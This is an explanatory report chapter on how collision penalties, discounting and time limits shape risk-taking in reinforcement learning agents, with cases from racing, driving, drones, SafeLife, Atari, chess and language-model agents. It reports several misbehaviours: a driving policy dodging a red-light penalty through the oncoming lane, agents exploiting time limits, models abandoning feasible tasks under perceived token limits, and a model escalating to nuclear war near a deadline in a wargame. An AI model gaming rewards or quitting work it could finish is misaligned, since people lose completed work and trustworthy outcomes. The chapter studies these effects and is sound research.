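In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost to a team of four leading human players by 86 points to 70, but they won the October rematch by 104 to 52. We can't attribute the improvement to the collision penalties, because the developers had also enlarged the networks, improved the training and changed the opponents. In July, the agents incurred two collision infractions and a warning, while the human team incurred one infraction. In October, on Sarthe, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty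 and two warnings.

No single policy had the right attitude for the whole Sarthe race. At the start, eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight series of bends, which always led to some bumping when they raced human drivers. After trying many reward functions, Wurman and colleagues used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. In an unofficial rematch straight afterwards, they used the starting policy throughout and got similar results.

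Sophy also took some unnecessary risks. It would fight to pass an opponent that was about to serve a penalty, whereas a strategic human might wait until the game forced that car to slow down. A short horizon may contribute to this, because at γ = 0.9896 an easy pass 30 seconds away counts for only about 4 per cent of its value.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) automates much of the search for a suitable reward. A language model writes candidate reward functions and sets their weights, and a learning algorithm trains a driver on each. A second model compares the drivers using video and trajectory data, and a person comments on the best one before the next round. On one track with one car, this produced drivers competitive with Sophy. Because each reward is judged by the driving it produces, designers don't have to guess in advance how large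 a collision penalty should be.

### Accepting collisions for speed

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) uses a highway simulator in which the agent drives on a four-lane road with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each step the agent earns up to 0.4 points for speed, rising from zero at 20 metres per second to the maximum at 30, and up to 0.1 points for keeping to the right. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode.

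In an example run, the agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Its survival rate rose from 4 to 37 per cent over the first million steps of training, and to 85 per cent by four million. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often. Rachum and colleagues explain that the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the additional collisions.

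The reward makes this plausible. With γ = 0.99, for example, a slow car that stays in the right-hand lane without crashing earns 0.1 points per step, which gives it a continuation value of 10. In a collision, it would lose 9.9 points of discounted future reward and receive a penalty of 1. Driving at full speed earns 0.4 points more per step, so it raises the expected return as long as the risk of a collision is below 0.4/10.9, or about 3.7 per cent per step. A car driving at that level of risk would crash after 27 steps on average.

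Most of the deterrent in this example comes from lost future reward. Removing the collision penalty would raise the break-even risk only to about 4 per cent. Reducing the break-even risk to 0.1 per cent would require a penalty of about 390 instead of 1. Because the collision penalty is the largest single number in the reward, a designer could easily overestimate how careful the agent would be.

Rachum and colleagues present the run to illustrate a way of measuring behaviour. They deliberately slowed the training and didn't vary the penalty or the discount factor, so the run shows the order of events but not what caused them. It also shows that an agent can look cautious partway through training and accept more collisions later, with no change in the reward.

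### One policy with several risk attitudes

An agent trained with one collision penalty learns a single attitude to collisions, so researchers in self-play driving train one policy with many penalties. Copies of the policy control many vehicles in the same simulated traffic, and the policy learns from their encounters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) builds on Gigaflow, a 2025 system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

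Sisask and colleagues trained their policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each vehicle gets a random collision coefficient C between 0 and 1 at the start of an episode. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points if it collides at v metres per second, and earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches on its route. The policy receives C as an input, along with the vehicle's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles.

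Because C is an input, the network can learn to respond to the same traffic differently for each value of C. Suppose that moving into a narrow gap gains 0.02 points but carries a 5 per cent chance of a collision at 10 metres per second. The collision penalty would be 2C, so the expected loss is 0.1C. If the collision loses no other points, the vehicle should take the gap when C is below 0.2 and wait when C is higher. Training includes similar gaps with many values of C, so the policy can learn where to switch. After training, the user sets C to choose how cautious the policy should be, much as RLEC lets a user state a confidence target for a language model.

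A collision also ends the vehicle's trajectory if C is 0.5 or more, so the total loss jumps at that value. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle with C = 0.49 loses 0.98 points in a collision and can continue. With C = 0.5, it loses 1 point and the rest of its route, which is worth up to 2 points before discounting if all eight waypoints are still ahead. The total loss can therefore triple, which could mislead a user who treated C as a smooth scale of caution.

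Sisask and colleagues checked whether the coefficient C affected behaviour by counting collisions during the last tenth of a training run. Pairs of vehicles that both had a C below 0.1 made up about 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one vehicle had a C below 0.1 in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent of all pairs if the coefficients are drawn independently. When one vehicle had a low C, the other's coefficient made little difference, because a careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one.

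Penalties for leaving the road had a more limited effect. Vehicles with very low coefficients left the road more often, but above 0.25 the coefficient made no visible difference, even past 0.5, where hitting the road edge starts to end the trajectory. Sisask and colleagues suggest that vehicles gain little by hitting the edge, so a small penalty is enough to deter them. This fits the earlier result that, once a penalty is large enough to rule out a behaviour, raising it further doesn't change the best policy.

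Even the most cautious setting doesn't guarantee safe driving. In tests on three sets of routes in another simulator, CARLA, Sisask and colleagues set every penalty coefficient to its maximum. Of their two policies, the one that was better at avoiding collisions was still involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, though it wasn't at fault in all of them. Like Sophy's fault-based rules, the penalty for running red lights covered less than its designers intended, because it applied only to the lane entering a junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, this policy avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

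*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to train a policy that then teaches a second, camera-based one. The collision coefficient ranges from 0 to 3, and a vehicle that collides loses that coefficient plus 0.1 times its speed. Even the most reckless vehicle, with a coefficient of 0, therefore loses 1 point for a collision at 10 metres per second, whereas a vehicle with C = 0 in the Tartu system has no collision penalty at any speed.

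A vehicle that collides in this system stops where it is and remains on the road as an obstacle. Its episode continues, but it can no longer reach its goal, which would have earned it 1 point. Stopping therefore removes most of its continuation value, as termination would. At 10 metres per second, a collision loses the vehicle about 2 points in total at the lowest coefficient and 5 at the highest. When they used the system, Rowe and colleagues set the coefficient to its maximum of 3.0 as part of a "careful-driver" setting.

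Neither system lets the user choose a collision rate. The coefficient sets how much a collision counts against other rewards, but the resulting number of collisions also depends on the traffic and on how well the policy drives. The user's choice is also limited to the risk attitudes covered in training. A coefficient of 10 is outside both policies' training ranges, so it might not have a sensible effect.

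### Drones that race the same way ahead or behind

In a race, the right amount of risk depends on the opponent's position. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built Swift, an autonomous racing drone that had no information about its opponent. In training, Swift earned reward for approaching the next gate, keeping that gate in its camera's view and flying smoothly. Hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area subtracted 5 points from its reward and ended the episode.

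Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and recorded the fastest race time. It aimed for the fastest expected finish whether it was ahead or behind. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may therefore have risked too much when leading and too little when trailing. Human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

Suppose a drone can fly the last lap steadily with a 2 per cent chance of crashing, or half a second faster with a 10 per cent chance. Its opponent flies at the steady pace and is certain to finish. If the drone leads by one second, it wins 98 per cent of the time by flying steadily and 90 per cent by flying fast. If it trails by 0.3 seconds, it never wins by flying steadily but wins 90 per cent of the time by flying fast. A policy that doesn't receive the gap as an input has to make the same choice in both cases.

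Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. These losses don't show that a larger crash penalty would have won more races, because nobody varied the penalty. Swift also never observed its opponent, so it couldn't have learned to avoid it. The race rules allowed a drone to continue after a crash if it could still fly, but Swift's training episodes ended at every crash. Like the Atari agents whose episodes ended at each lost life, Swift had no opportunity to learn what to do next.

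In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) gave their drones the relative positions and velocities of all opponents. They trained a policy against a "league" of its own earlier versions and twenty other policies with different racing styles. In real three-lap races, they measured how much of the distance each drone completed before a collision ended its race.

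| Race | League-trained policy | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One against one, 5 races | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against one human, 4 races | 92% | 58% |

The human pilot was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced against Swift. He usually trailed, and Geles and colleagues observed him trying increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up. Schaepper said that falling behind early often forces pilots to take riskier lines. The learned policies kept similar safety margins whether ahead or behind.

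The difference is large, but it comes from nine races with one pilot, and the policies had precise position data that he lacked. It also doesn't show that his attitude to risk was wrong. As in the last-lap example, a pilot who is behind and cares only about winning should take more risk. Every crash lowers his completion rate, even if taking that risk was his only chance of winning.

The policy's reward gives it little incentive to behave as he did. It earns 1 point per metre of progress toward the next gate, and at most 0.01 points per step for its place in the race. At a typical speed of about 15 metres per second, with 50 decisions per second and γ = 0.985, its continuation value from progress alone is about 20 points. A collision with another drone at 20 metres per second usually ends the episode and adds a penalty of 1.2 points. Moving permanently from last place to first in a four-drone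 race is worth about 0.5 points, which on its own would justify an added crash risk of only about 2.4 per cent. The policy observes its competitors' positions, but its reward depends little on beating them.

Geles and colleagues also ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races between policies trained in different ways. Policies trained alone, without information about opponents, had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but crashed most and failed to finish the majority of their races. League-trained policies averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate. Most crashes were collisions with other drones. The single-agent policies therefore crashed more mainly because they had no information about their rivals, not because they had a lower crash penalty.

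Those policies nevertheless won the most races. Geles and colleagues point out that the higher win rate may outweigh the crashes if only first place counts, but that their league-trained policy is preferable under any scoring that rewards consistent finishing. How large that reward must be depends on the policies' results. Suppose a risky policy wins 35 per cent of its races and crashes in the rest, while a safer one wins 25 per cent and comes second in another 35 per cent. The risky policy is better if only a win scores, but the safer one is better once second place is worth more than about 29 per cent of a win.

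The risky policy's advantage also depends on its opponents. When four copies of a single-agent policy raced one another, they chose the same racing line and had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. A policy that never yields does best when its rivals avoid it, so it would win fewer races if every team chose such a policy for its winning record.

Designers can adjust the balance between speed and crash risk without changing how they score races. Geles and colleagues varied a coefficient that controls the penalty for flying close to another drone and part of the penalty for hitting one. Lower values gave faster, riskier flight, while higher values gave slower flight with fewer crashes. They chose an intermediate value, at which the policies completed over 89 per cent of the race distance against copies of themselves.

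### When the agent gives up the task

A penalty may also have no useful intermediate setting. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* covers experiments in SafeLife, a set of tasks where an agent moves around a grid of living cells. The agent may have to create patterns, remove them or reach an exit, and it receives a penalty for disturbing other patterns on the way. This penalty doesn't end the episode, so the experiments can't show how agents respond to termination, but they can show what happens when a designer raises a penalty to try to make an agent safer.

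In the pattern-removal task, the size of the penalty made little difference while it was small. Once its coefficient passed about 0.35, the agents' performance fell quickly, and soon afterwards their side effects dropped to nearly zero because they had stopped doing the task. Agents with penalties between these two points did badly on both performance and safety.

Part of this can happen even if agents learn perfectly. Suppose an agent can work carelessly for 10 points with 20 side effects, work carefully for 4 points with 10 side effects, or do nothing. Careless work is best while the penalty per side effect is below 0.5, and doing nothing is best above it. Careful work is never best. If careful work earned 6 points, it would be best for penalties between 0.4 and 0.6. A better method of working carefully can therefore make careful work the best choice when changing the penalty alone could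 not.

That explains a sudden switch, but not a range of penalties over which performance falls and safety doesn't improve. As the penalty rises, an optimal agent gives up task reward only if doing so reduces its side effects. The poor results in that range therefore suggest that the agents hadn't found the best policy for their reward.

In the harder pattern-creation task, agents could earn moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. On a score combining the two, every trained agent did worse than one that did nothing. The experimenters had kept γ at 0.97 because agents that were still exploring tended to destroy their own patterns by accident. If an agent earns 1 point for a pattern and loses it 20 steps later, its net discounted reward is 0.46 points at γ = 0.97 but only 0.02 at γ = 0.999, so with the higher γ it would have had almost no incentive to start.

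In the navigation task, the experimenters varied both γ and the side-effect penalty. Raising γ had only a weak effect on the overall score, although they had expected it to help agents find distant exits. The penalty mattered much more. This fits a penalty that doesn't end the episode, because the agent keeps most of its continuation value, so raising γ adds little to what it loses by incurring the penalty. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial, and no setting reliably taught the agents to avoid the fragile patterns and walk through the robust ones.

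## Time limits and gambling near the end

The closer an agent is to a time limit, the less future reward it has to lose by crashing. Nothing that happens after the last step affects the return. If the episode ends at the finish line, a racing car that crosses it and then hits a wall has the same return as one that brakes safely.

The earlier backward calculation, in which the best policy gambles only in the last 35 steps, assumed that the agent could observe how many steps remained, but many agents in training can't. The Farama Foundation explains that agents don't observe the time limits in its widely used library of training tasks, Gym (now Gymnasium). If a robot is in the same position at step 10 and at step 990, the agent can't distinguish the two moments and has to treat them alike.

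### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues isolate the effect in a game with two states. In state A, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to state B and gain 1 point. Once in B, it cannot leave and loses 1 point at every remaining step. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, T. An agent that can observe the time stays in A until the last step and then jumps, so it gains the point and the episode ends before it loses any.

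According to the paper, the best feasible policy for an agent that can't tell the time is to stay in A forever. This is right for episodes of three or more steps, but in a two-step episode, an agent that jumps with probability one half at each step does better, earning a quarter of a point on average.

Discounting alone would make the agent jump only if γ were below 0.5, because only then does jumping now beat waiting one step and then jumping, however many steps remain. At the usual values of γ, which are much higher, the agent jumps because of the time limit. If state B represents a broken robot, telling the agent the time changes its policy from never breaking the robot to breaking it in every episode.

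### One slot from the exit

In Queue of Cars, knowing the time can also make an agent more careful. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, reaching the exit earns 1 point, and there is no discounting. As before, the car advances with probability 0.5 if it waits and 0.8 if it overtakes, but overtaking also has a 0.1 chance of a crash. We assume the car otherwise stays where it is.

With one step left, overtaking is better, by 0.8 to 0.5. A crash loses nothing, because a car that is still in the queue at the end also scores zero. With two steps left, the comparison is:

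wait first, then overtake if necessary: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

overtake first, then again if necessary: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

Waiting is now better because it usually leaves the car able to try again. A driver who knows how many steps remain waits once, overtakes only if waiting fails, and crashes 5 per cent of the time. A driver who doesn't know whether one or two steps remain does best by overtaking both times, but reaches the exit slightly less often and crashes 11 per cent of the time.

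Discounting can reverse the choice. With two steps left, waiting first is worth 0.5 + 0.4γ and overtaking first is worth 0.8 + 0.08γ, so overtaking is better when γ is below 0.9375. Without a time limit, the threshold was about 0.857. An agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore wait if it had unlimited time but overtake with two steps left.

Farther back in the queue, without discounting, the best action is to overtake if the chance of reaching the exit from the present slot, with one step fewer, is less than three-quarters of the chance from the next slot. This means overtaking with two or three steps left from two slots away, and with four or five steps left from four slots away.

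Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the full nine-slot game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their overtaking based on that time and their distance from the exit. The others could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each slot, and they settled on different, suboptimal mixtures depending on the random seed.

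### Nineteen control tasks and a photo finish

The larger experiment used 19 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot walk. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on each task with and without the remaining time, scaled from −1 to 1, as an extra input. They used the same ten random seeds on each task. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, except in one task with a limit of 50. They repeated the comparison with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1.

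Adding a clock to the agent's input improved scores and made training more stable on several of the tasks. With γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock often performed about equally at first, but the one without a clock later stopped improving. As a walking robot gets better, it falls less and reaches the time limit more often. The same position can then be followed by hundreds of points in one episode and by nothing in the next, and an agent without a clock cannot tell these cases apart. With γ = 1, the two outcomes differ even more because distant rewards count in full, and training without a clock often failed badly.

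The gamble near the end appeared in the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and the episode ends if it falls. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent that received the time as an input hopped efficiently for most of the episode, then leapt forward just before the limit, gaining some distance and already falling when time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The agent without the time input didn't learn to do this. A robot that leaps at step 150 loses the second half of its run, so the leap increases total reward only if the agent can time it.

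Hiding the clock from an agent doesn't reliably prevent gambling near the end. Agents can sometimes infer the time from other inputs, such as how far they have travelled. An agent that can't infer it may gamble throughout the episode, as in the two-step queue.

### When the limit exists only for training

Whether the leap is a fault depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the task is to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps, and nobody needs the robot afterwards, leaping and falling at the end is correct. If the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, and stops each episode at 300 steps only for convenience, the agent has learned the wrong task.

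There are good reasons to stop early. Short episodes let an agent practise from many starting positions, and they keep it from wandering in circles for hours. The error is to record the stop as a real end. Like DQN, the Atari algorithm, most reinforcement learning algorithms bootstrap, except where an episode really ends:

after termination: target = r

otherwise: target = r + γV(next situation)

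If the algorithm uses the first line when time runs out, the agent learns as if the world ended there. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step indefinitely and γ = 0.99, so continuing is worth 100 points. If it trains in 200-step episodes and can't observe how much time is left, each step seems to carry a 1 in 200 chance of ending everything, and its estimate of the value of continuing settles at about 67. With 50-step episodes, the estimate settles at about 34. By the break-even rule, a robot that undervalues its future by a third is too willing to risk that future.

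The size of the error also depends on how the agent behaves, which can make training unstable. In the earlier choice between a safe 1 point and a risky 6, an agent with γ = 0.999 and no real time limit should play safe. If it plays safe in 100-step training episodes, it meets one false ending every 100 steps. This lowers its effective discount factor to about 0.989, just below the break-even value of 0.9901, so gambling looks better. Once the agent gambles, fewer than one episode in a hundred reaches the limit. It then meets almost no false endings, so playing safe looks better again.

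Pardo and colleagues fix the error by using the second line of the formula whenever time runs out, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. A hopper that is falling at step 300 then gets the low value of that state, so the agent no longer gains by leaping. They trained an agent this way on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. After training on 50-step episodes, agents with the fix reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than agents without it.

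In a small grid world, the choice of objective changes where an agent goes. The agent gets 50 points for reaching one corner, 20 for reaching the opposite corner, and −1 for each move, and training episodes last three steps. An agent that can see how many steps remain goes to the nearest goal it can reach in time and otherwise stays put. An agent that can't see the steps remaining, but is trained to count the rewards it could still have earned after the cutoff, goes to the 50-point corner, which is best if time is unlimited. The standard agent, trained without either change, always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too few steps left to get there.

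The mistake was common. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four search results for DQN tutorials and found that only one handled time limits correctly. Gym had used a single "done" signal for both true endings and time limits, and most programmers overlooked the extra field that distinguished them. Since version 0.26, it has returned separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals, so old code breaks instead of silently continuing with the error. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on safe control, calls bootstrapping at time limits standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

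The repair depends on a reliable estimate of the last situation's value, which an agent may not have early in training. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets each recorded episode run past its nominal limit until any later rewards would barely change the return. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, 459 extra steps are enough to keep the error in the return below 1 point. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes a related error in evaluating robot arms, where some methods assume that an attempt that ran out of time would never have succeeded, and so underestimate the policy.

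Bootstrapping past the time limit is wrong when the task actually ends there, because it credits the agent with rewards it will never receive. The Farama Foundation classes such an ending as a termination, even though it happens at a fixed time, and says the agent needs to know the time remaining.

In some tasks, the designer cares about what is left when time runs out. A delivery robot's shift may finish at six, but the company needs the robot again the next morning. The designer can give the agent a bonus for finishing intact. In the gambling example without discounting, a final bonus of more than 100 points stops the agent from gambling at any step. This has the same effect as a termination penalty of that size, because an agent that fails loses the bonus.

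### Reaching a goal by a deadline

In the cases so far, the time limit encourages gambling by removing future reward. If the agent must also reach a target by the deadline, it has another reason to gamble, because a near miss earns it nothing.

Suppose a player has 80 dollars, needs 100, and can bet any part of their money on a coin that wins 60 per cent of the time at even odds. With two tosses left, the best plan is to stake 20. If the player loses, they have 60 dollars and one toss left, and have to stake 40. The plan succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. After a loss, the stake rises from a quarter of the player's wealth to two-thirds. A player who maximised expected log wealth would stake a fifth of their money both times.

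In *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, Browne (1997) solved the problem for an investor who can trade continuously. The policy most likely to reach the goal has the same result as buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a share price is above a set level on a set date, and nothing otherwise. If the investor can choose among several shares, the option is on the growth-optimal portfolio, which maximises expected log wealth.

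With one share and no interest, the standard formula for replicating such an option gives the amount to hold in the share:

b × φ(z) / (σ√τ)

Here b is the goal, σ is the share's yearly volatility and τ is the time left in years. The number z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction x/b of the area to its left, where x is current wealth, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The share's expected growth doesn't appear in the formula. With a volatility of 20 per cent, the investor should hold these multiples of current wealth in the share:

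| Wealth as a share of the goal | One year left | One month left | One week left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 13.8 | 28.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Any multiple above 1 requires borrowing. The amount at risk grows as the deadline approaches and as the investor falls further behind, and it drops to zero once the investor reaches the goal. If the share's expected growth is 6 per cent a year, an investor with 80 per cent of the goal and one year left has an 87 per cent chance of reaching it and otherwise loses everything. Simply holding the share for the year gives an 18 per cent chance of ending above the goal, with no risk of losing everything.

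These multiples are a limiting case, since no real investor can trade continuously and borrow without limit. But the same incentive applies to any agent that earns 1 point for reaching a target in time and nothing for falling short. Such an agent is risk-neutral about its return, but strongly risk-seeking about everything else when it is behind.

The designer can reduce the gambling by making the size of the shortfall matter. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's result to investors with different degrees of aversion to a shortfall. In the coin game, a player with 60 dollars and one toss left stakes 40 to maximise the chance of reaching 100 or to minimise the expected shortfall, but only 8 to minimise the expected square of the shortfall.

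### Language models near a limit

Language-model agents work under limits on steps, time and tokens (the word fragments they read and write). Whether such a limit encourages gambling depends on what the agent loses by reaching it. Suppose a model has a draft answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right. More work would raise this to 80 per cent, but the model might run out of tokens first and score zero. It should continue only if that risk is below 25 per cent, so a model that overestimates the risk will stop too early.

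Most of the measured behaviour is cautious in this way. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles that all fitted within the models' token limits. Models sometimes gave up, stating that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 5 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. After adjusting for model and puzzle difficulty, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed this worry, which developers call context anxiety.

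Models that called the task too long overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 per cent, while the others underestimated them by 19 per cent. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that the overestimates lead models to give up. However, they asked for the estimates after each answer, so calling the task too long may have led a model to raise its estimate.

They also fine-tuned a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that expressed no such worry. On five-disk puzzles it hadn't trained on, the rate of context anxiety fell from 28 to 12 per cent, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. When they trained a version on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, accuracy fell to 47 per cent. Further training can therefore change the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show what originally caused it.

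Anthropic observed the same tendency in long programming jobs. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model wrapped up work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit, the most text it can handle at once. Summarising the earlier work to free up space didn't fix the problem, so the developers restarted the agent with a fresh context and handover notes. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, mostly did not wrap up early. Anthropic gives no figures for either model.

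In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on document research and gave them a tool for replacing old material with a summary. When warned that the context was nearly full, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly finished and returned an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly freed up space and continued.

A further test removed an instruction to consider summarising only at 85 per cent of the token limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 then first summarised at a median of 29 per cent of the limit, instead of about 84 per cent. At that limit and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software decided when to summarise. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long attempts during training, and suggest that this may have taught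 it to save tokens even when it had plenty. This explanation fits the break-even rule, because such a penalty resembles a step cost, but nobody has tested it by training the model without the penalty.

Like the control agents, language models can handle deadlines better when they know how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was given only the total time at the start, 4 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 32 per cent when it was shown the remaining time at every turn. The offers were about as generous in both conditions, but agents shown the remaining time accepted them far more often. Near a deadline, accepting an offer is safer than gambling on a better one, so in this case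 showing the remaining time made the agents more cautious.

Under a limit on turns instead of minutes, the same model reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time, so it could negotiate well enough. A repeated reminder to act with urgency, with no number, worked better than the countdown. The effect varied between models, and only five of ten comparisons were statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues studied only finished models and didn't test whether training had caused the differences.

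The losing side did gamble in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 games, 12 of which had a stated deadline. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 is full strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn. A random accident built into the game turned the campaign into full nuclear war.

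The break-even rule would predict this for a player about to lose everything at a known time. The evidence is thin, though. The deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so the stories in those scenarios may have caused some of the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a median peak of about 850 with or without a deadline. Payne suggests that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the deadline overcame this reluctance, but had no access to the model's training and no version without preference training to compare it with.

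*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines how training on tasks with many steps affects agents. Reinforcement learning mainly helped them recover from errors and do better late in long attempts, and it didn't consistently improve their individual actions. The gains may therefore shrink or reverse when an agent has few steps. An agent that has learned to rely on correcting its mistakes is poorly suited to a short task where a mistake, such as deleting a database, can't be undone.

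## Long horizons and stalling

When the time limit is far away, an agent may have the opposite fault to last-minute gambling and stall, prolonging the episode without getting on with the task. Stalling has three separate causes: the agent may earn reward for every step it survives, finishing later may be worth as much as finishing now, or trying to make progress may risk something the agent has already secured.

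### When staying alive pays

Suppose finishing a task earns R and ends the episode, and every step before that earns a survival bonus b. Finishing now is worth R, while waiting one step and then finishing is worth b + γR. Waiting is better if

R < b/(1 − γ)

The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it never finishes. With a bonus of 1, the threshold is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a prize of 50 is large enough only in the first case. At γ = 1 with no time limit, no prize is large enough. This is why Gao's grid robot never leaves if ordinary squares have a positive reward.

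Pardo and colleagues saw a robot stall in the Hopper task, which gives a bonus for staying upright as well as a reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes with γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stand still, which earned it at least the bonus. A better policy was available, since the agent with a clock learned to hop.

Standing still can, however, be the better choice for a robot that hops badly. Suppose the bonus is 1 point per step, hopping earns 2 more per step, and a clumsy hopper has a 1.4 per cent chance of falling at each step. Over 300 steps at γ = 1, standing still earns 300 points and hopping earns about 211 on average. At γ = 0.99, standing still is worth 95 and hopping 126. The difference arises because γ = 1 gives full weight to the later bonuses that a fall would forfeit. At γ = 1, hopping becomes worthwhile only when the risk of a fall drops below about 0.9 per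 cent per step. A robot that stands still gets no practice at reducing that risk.

This arithmetic is only one possible explanation, because training without a clock was unstable at γ = 1 anyway, and Pardo and colleagues did not repeat the run without the bonus.

Some Atari games let a competent player go on indefinitely. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents never die in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, so their scores are roughly proportional to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. These agents score throughout, so they aren't stalling, but their results depend more on the time limit than on their skill. Three leading algorithms had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out.

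Researchers have disagreed about where to set the limit. The developers of the Atari test suite introduced one because a few games might otherwise never end. Machado and colleagues used 5 minutes, and most later papers used 30. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* argues against any such limit, partly because people took several hours to set the human records. The choice affects the conclusions. Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, beat the human world record in none of 58 games with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit.

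Removing the limit exposed a bug in the Atari software. BattleZone sometimes froze in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. The paper therefore recommends ending an episode after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours regardless of reward. The five-minute rule wouldn't stop the motionless hopper, which earns a reward at every step.

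### When delay costs nothing

An agent can also stall when it gets no reward for surviving. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program, learns by playing against itself. It is trained to predict whether a game will end in a win, a draw or a loss, and a win in 100 moves counts as much as a win in 10. In a winning position, many moves therefore look equally good to it, and it can keep making moves that don't bring the win closer, which chess players call shuffling.

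Oliver Brausch, who wrote another chess program, reported in a forum thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018–2020), that Lc0 version 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish 11, a leading conventional program, in the middlegame. In won endgames, he wrote, it then gave pieces away for nothing and played properly only when it neared the limit of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

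Brausch posted a game from May 2020 that he considered won from move 40. At move 128, Stockfish calculated that Lc0 could checkmate it in seven moves. Instead, Lc0 promoted a pawn to a rook at move 135, not a queen, and let Stockfish take its knight at move 143. That left a king and rook against a lone king, which is still an easy win, and Lc0 gave checkmate at move 192. This was the 97th turn by either player since the last capture. The fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw after the 100th, which gave Lc0 a deadline that its objective did not.

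This is one game from one user, and the other complaints in the thread are weaker evidence. In 2018, one participant called Lc0's failure to beat the program Pedone disgusting, but another checked the endgame in a database of solved positions and found that the game had reached a theoretical draw. The version of Lc0 playing then had also spent most of its training with a bug in its handling of the fifty-move rule.

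The developers addressed shuffling in version 0.25, announced in *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). This version supports an additional neural network output, the "moves left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. They hoped that the search could use this prediction to choose the shorter route to a win, and that using it to generate training games would teach later networks to avoid shuffling even without the prediction. The announcement came before the developers had trained such networks, and it reports no measured effect.

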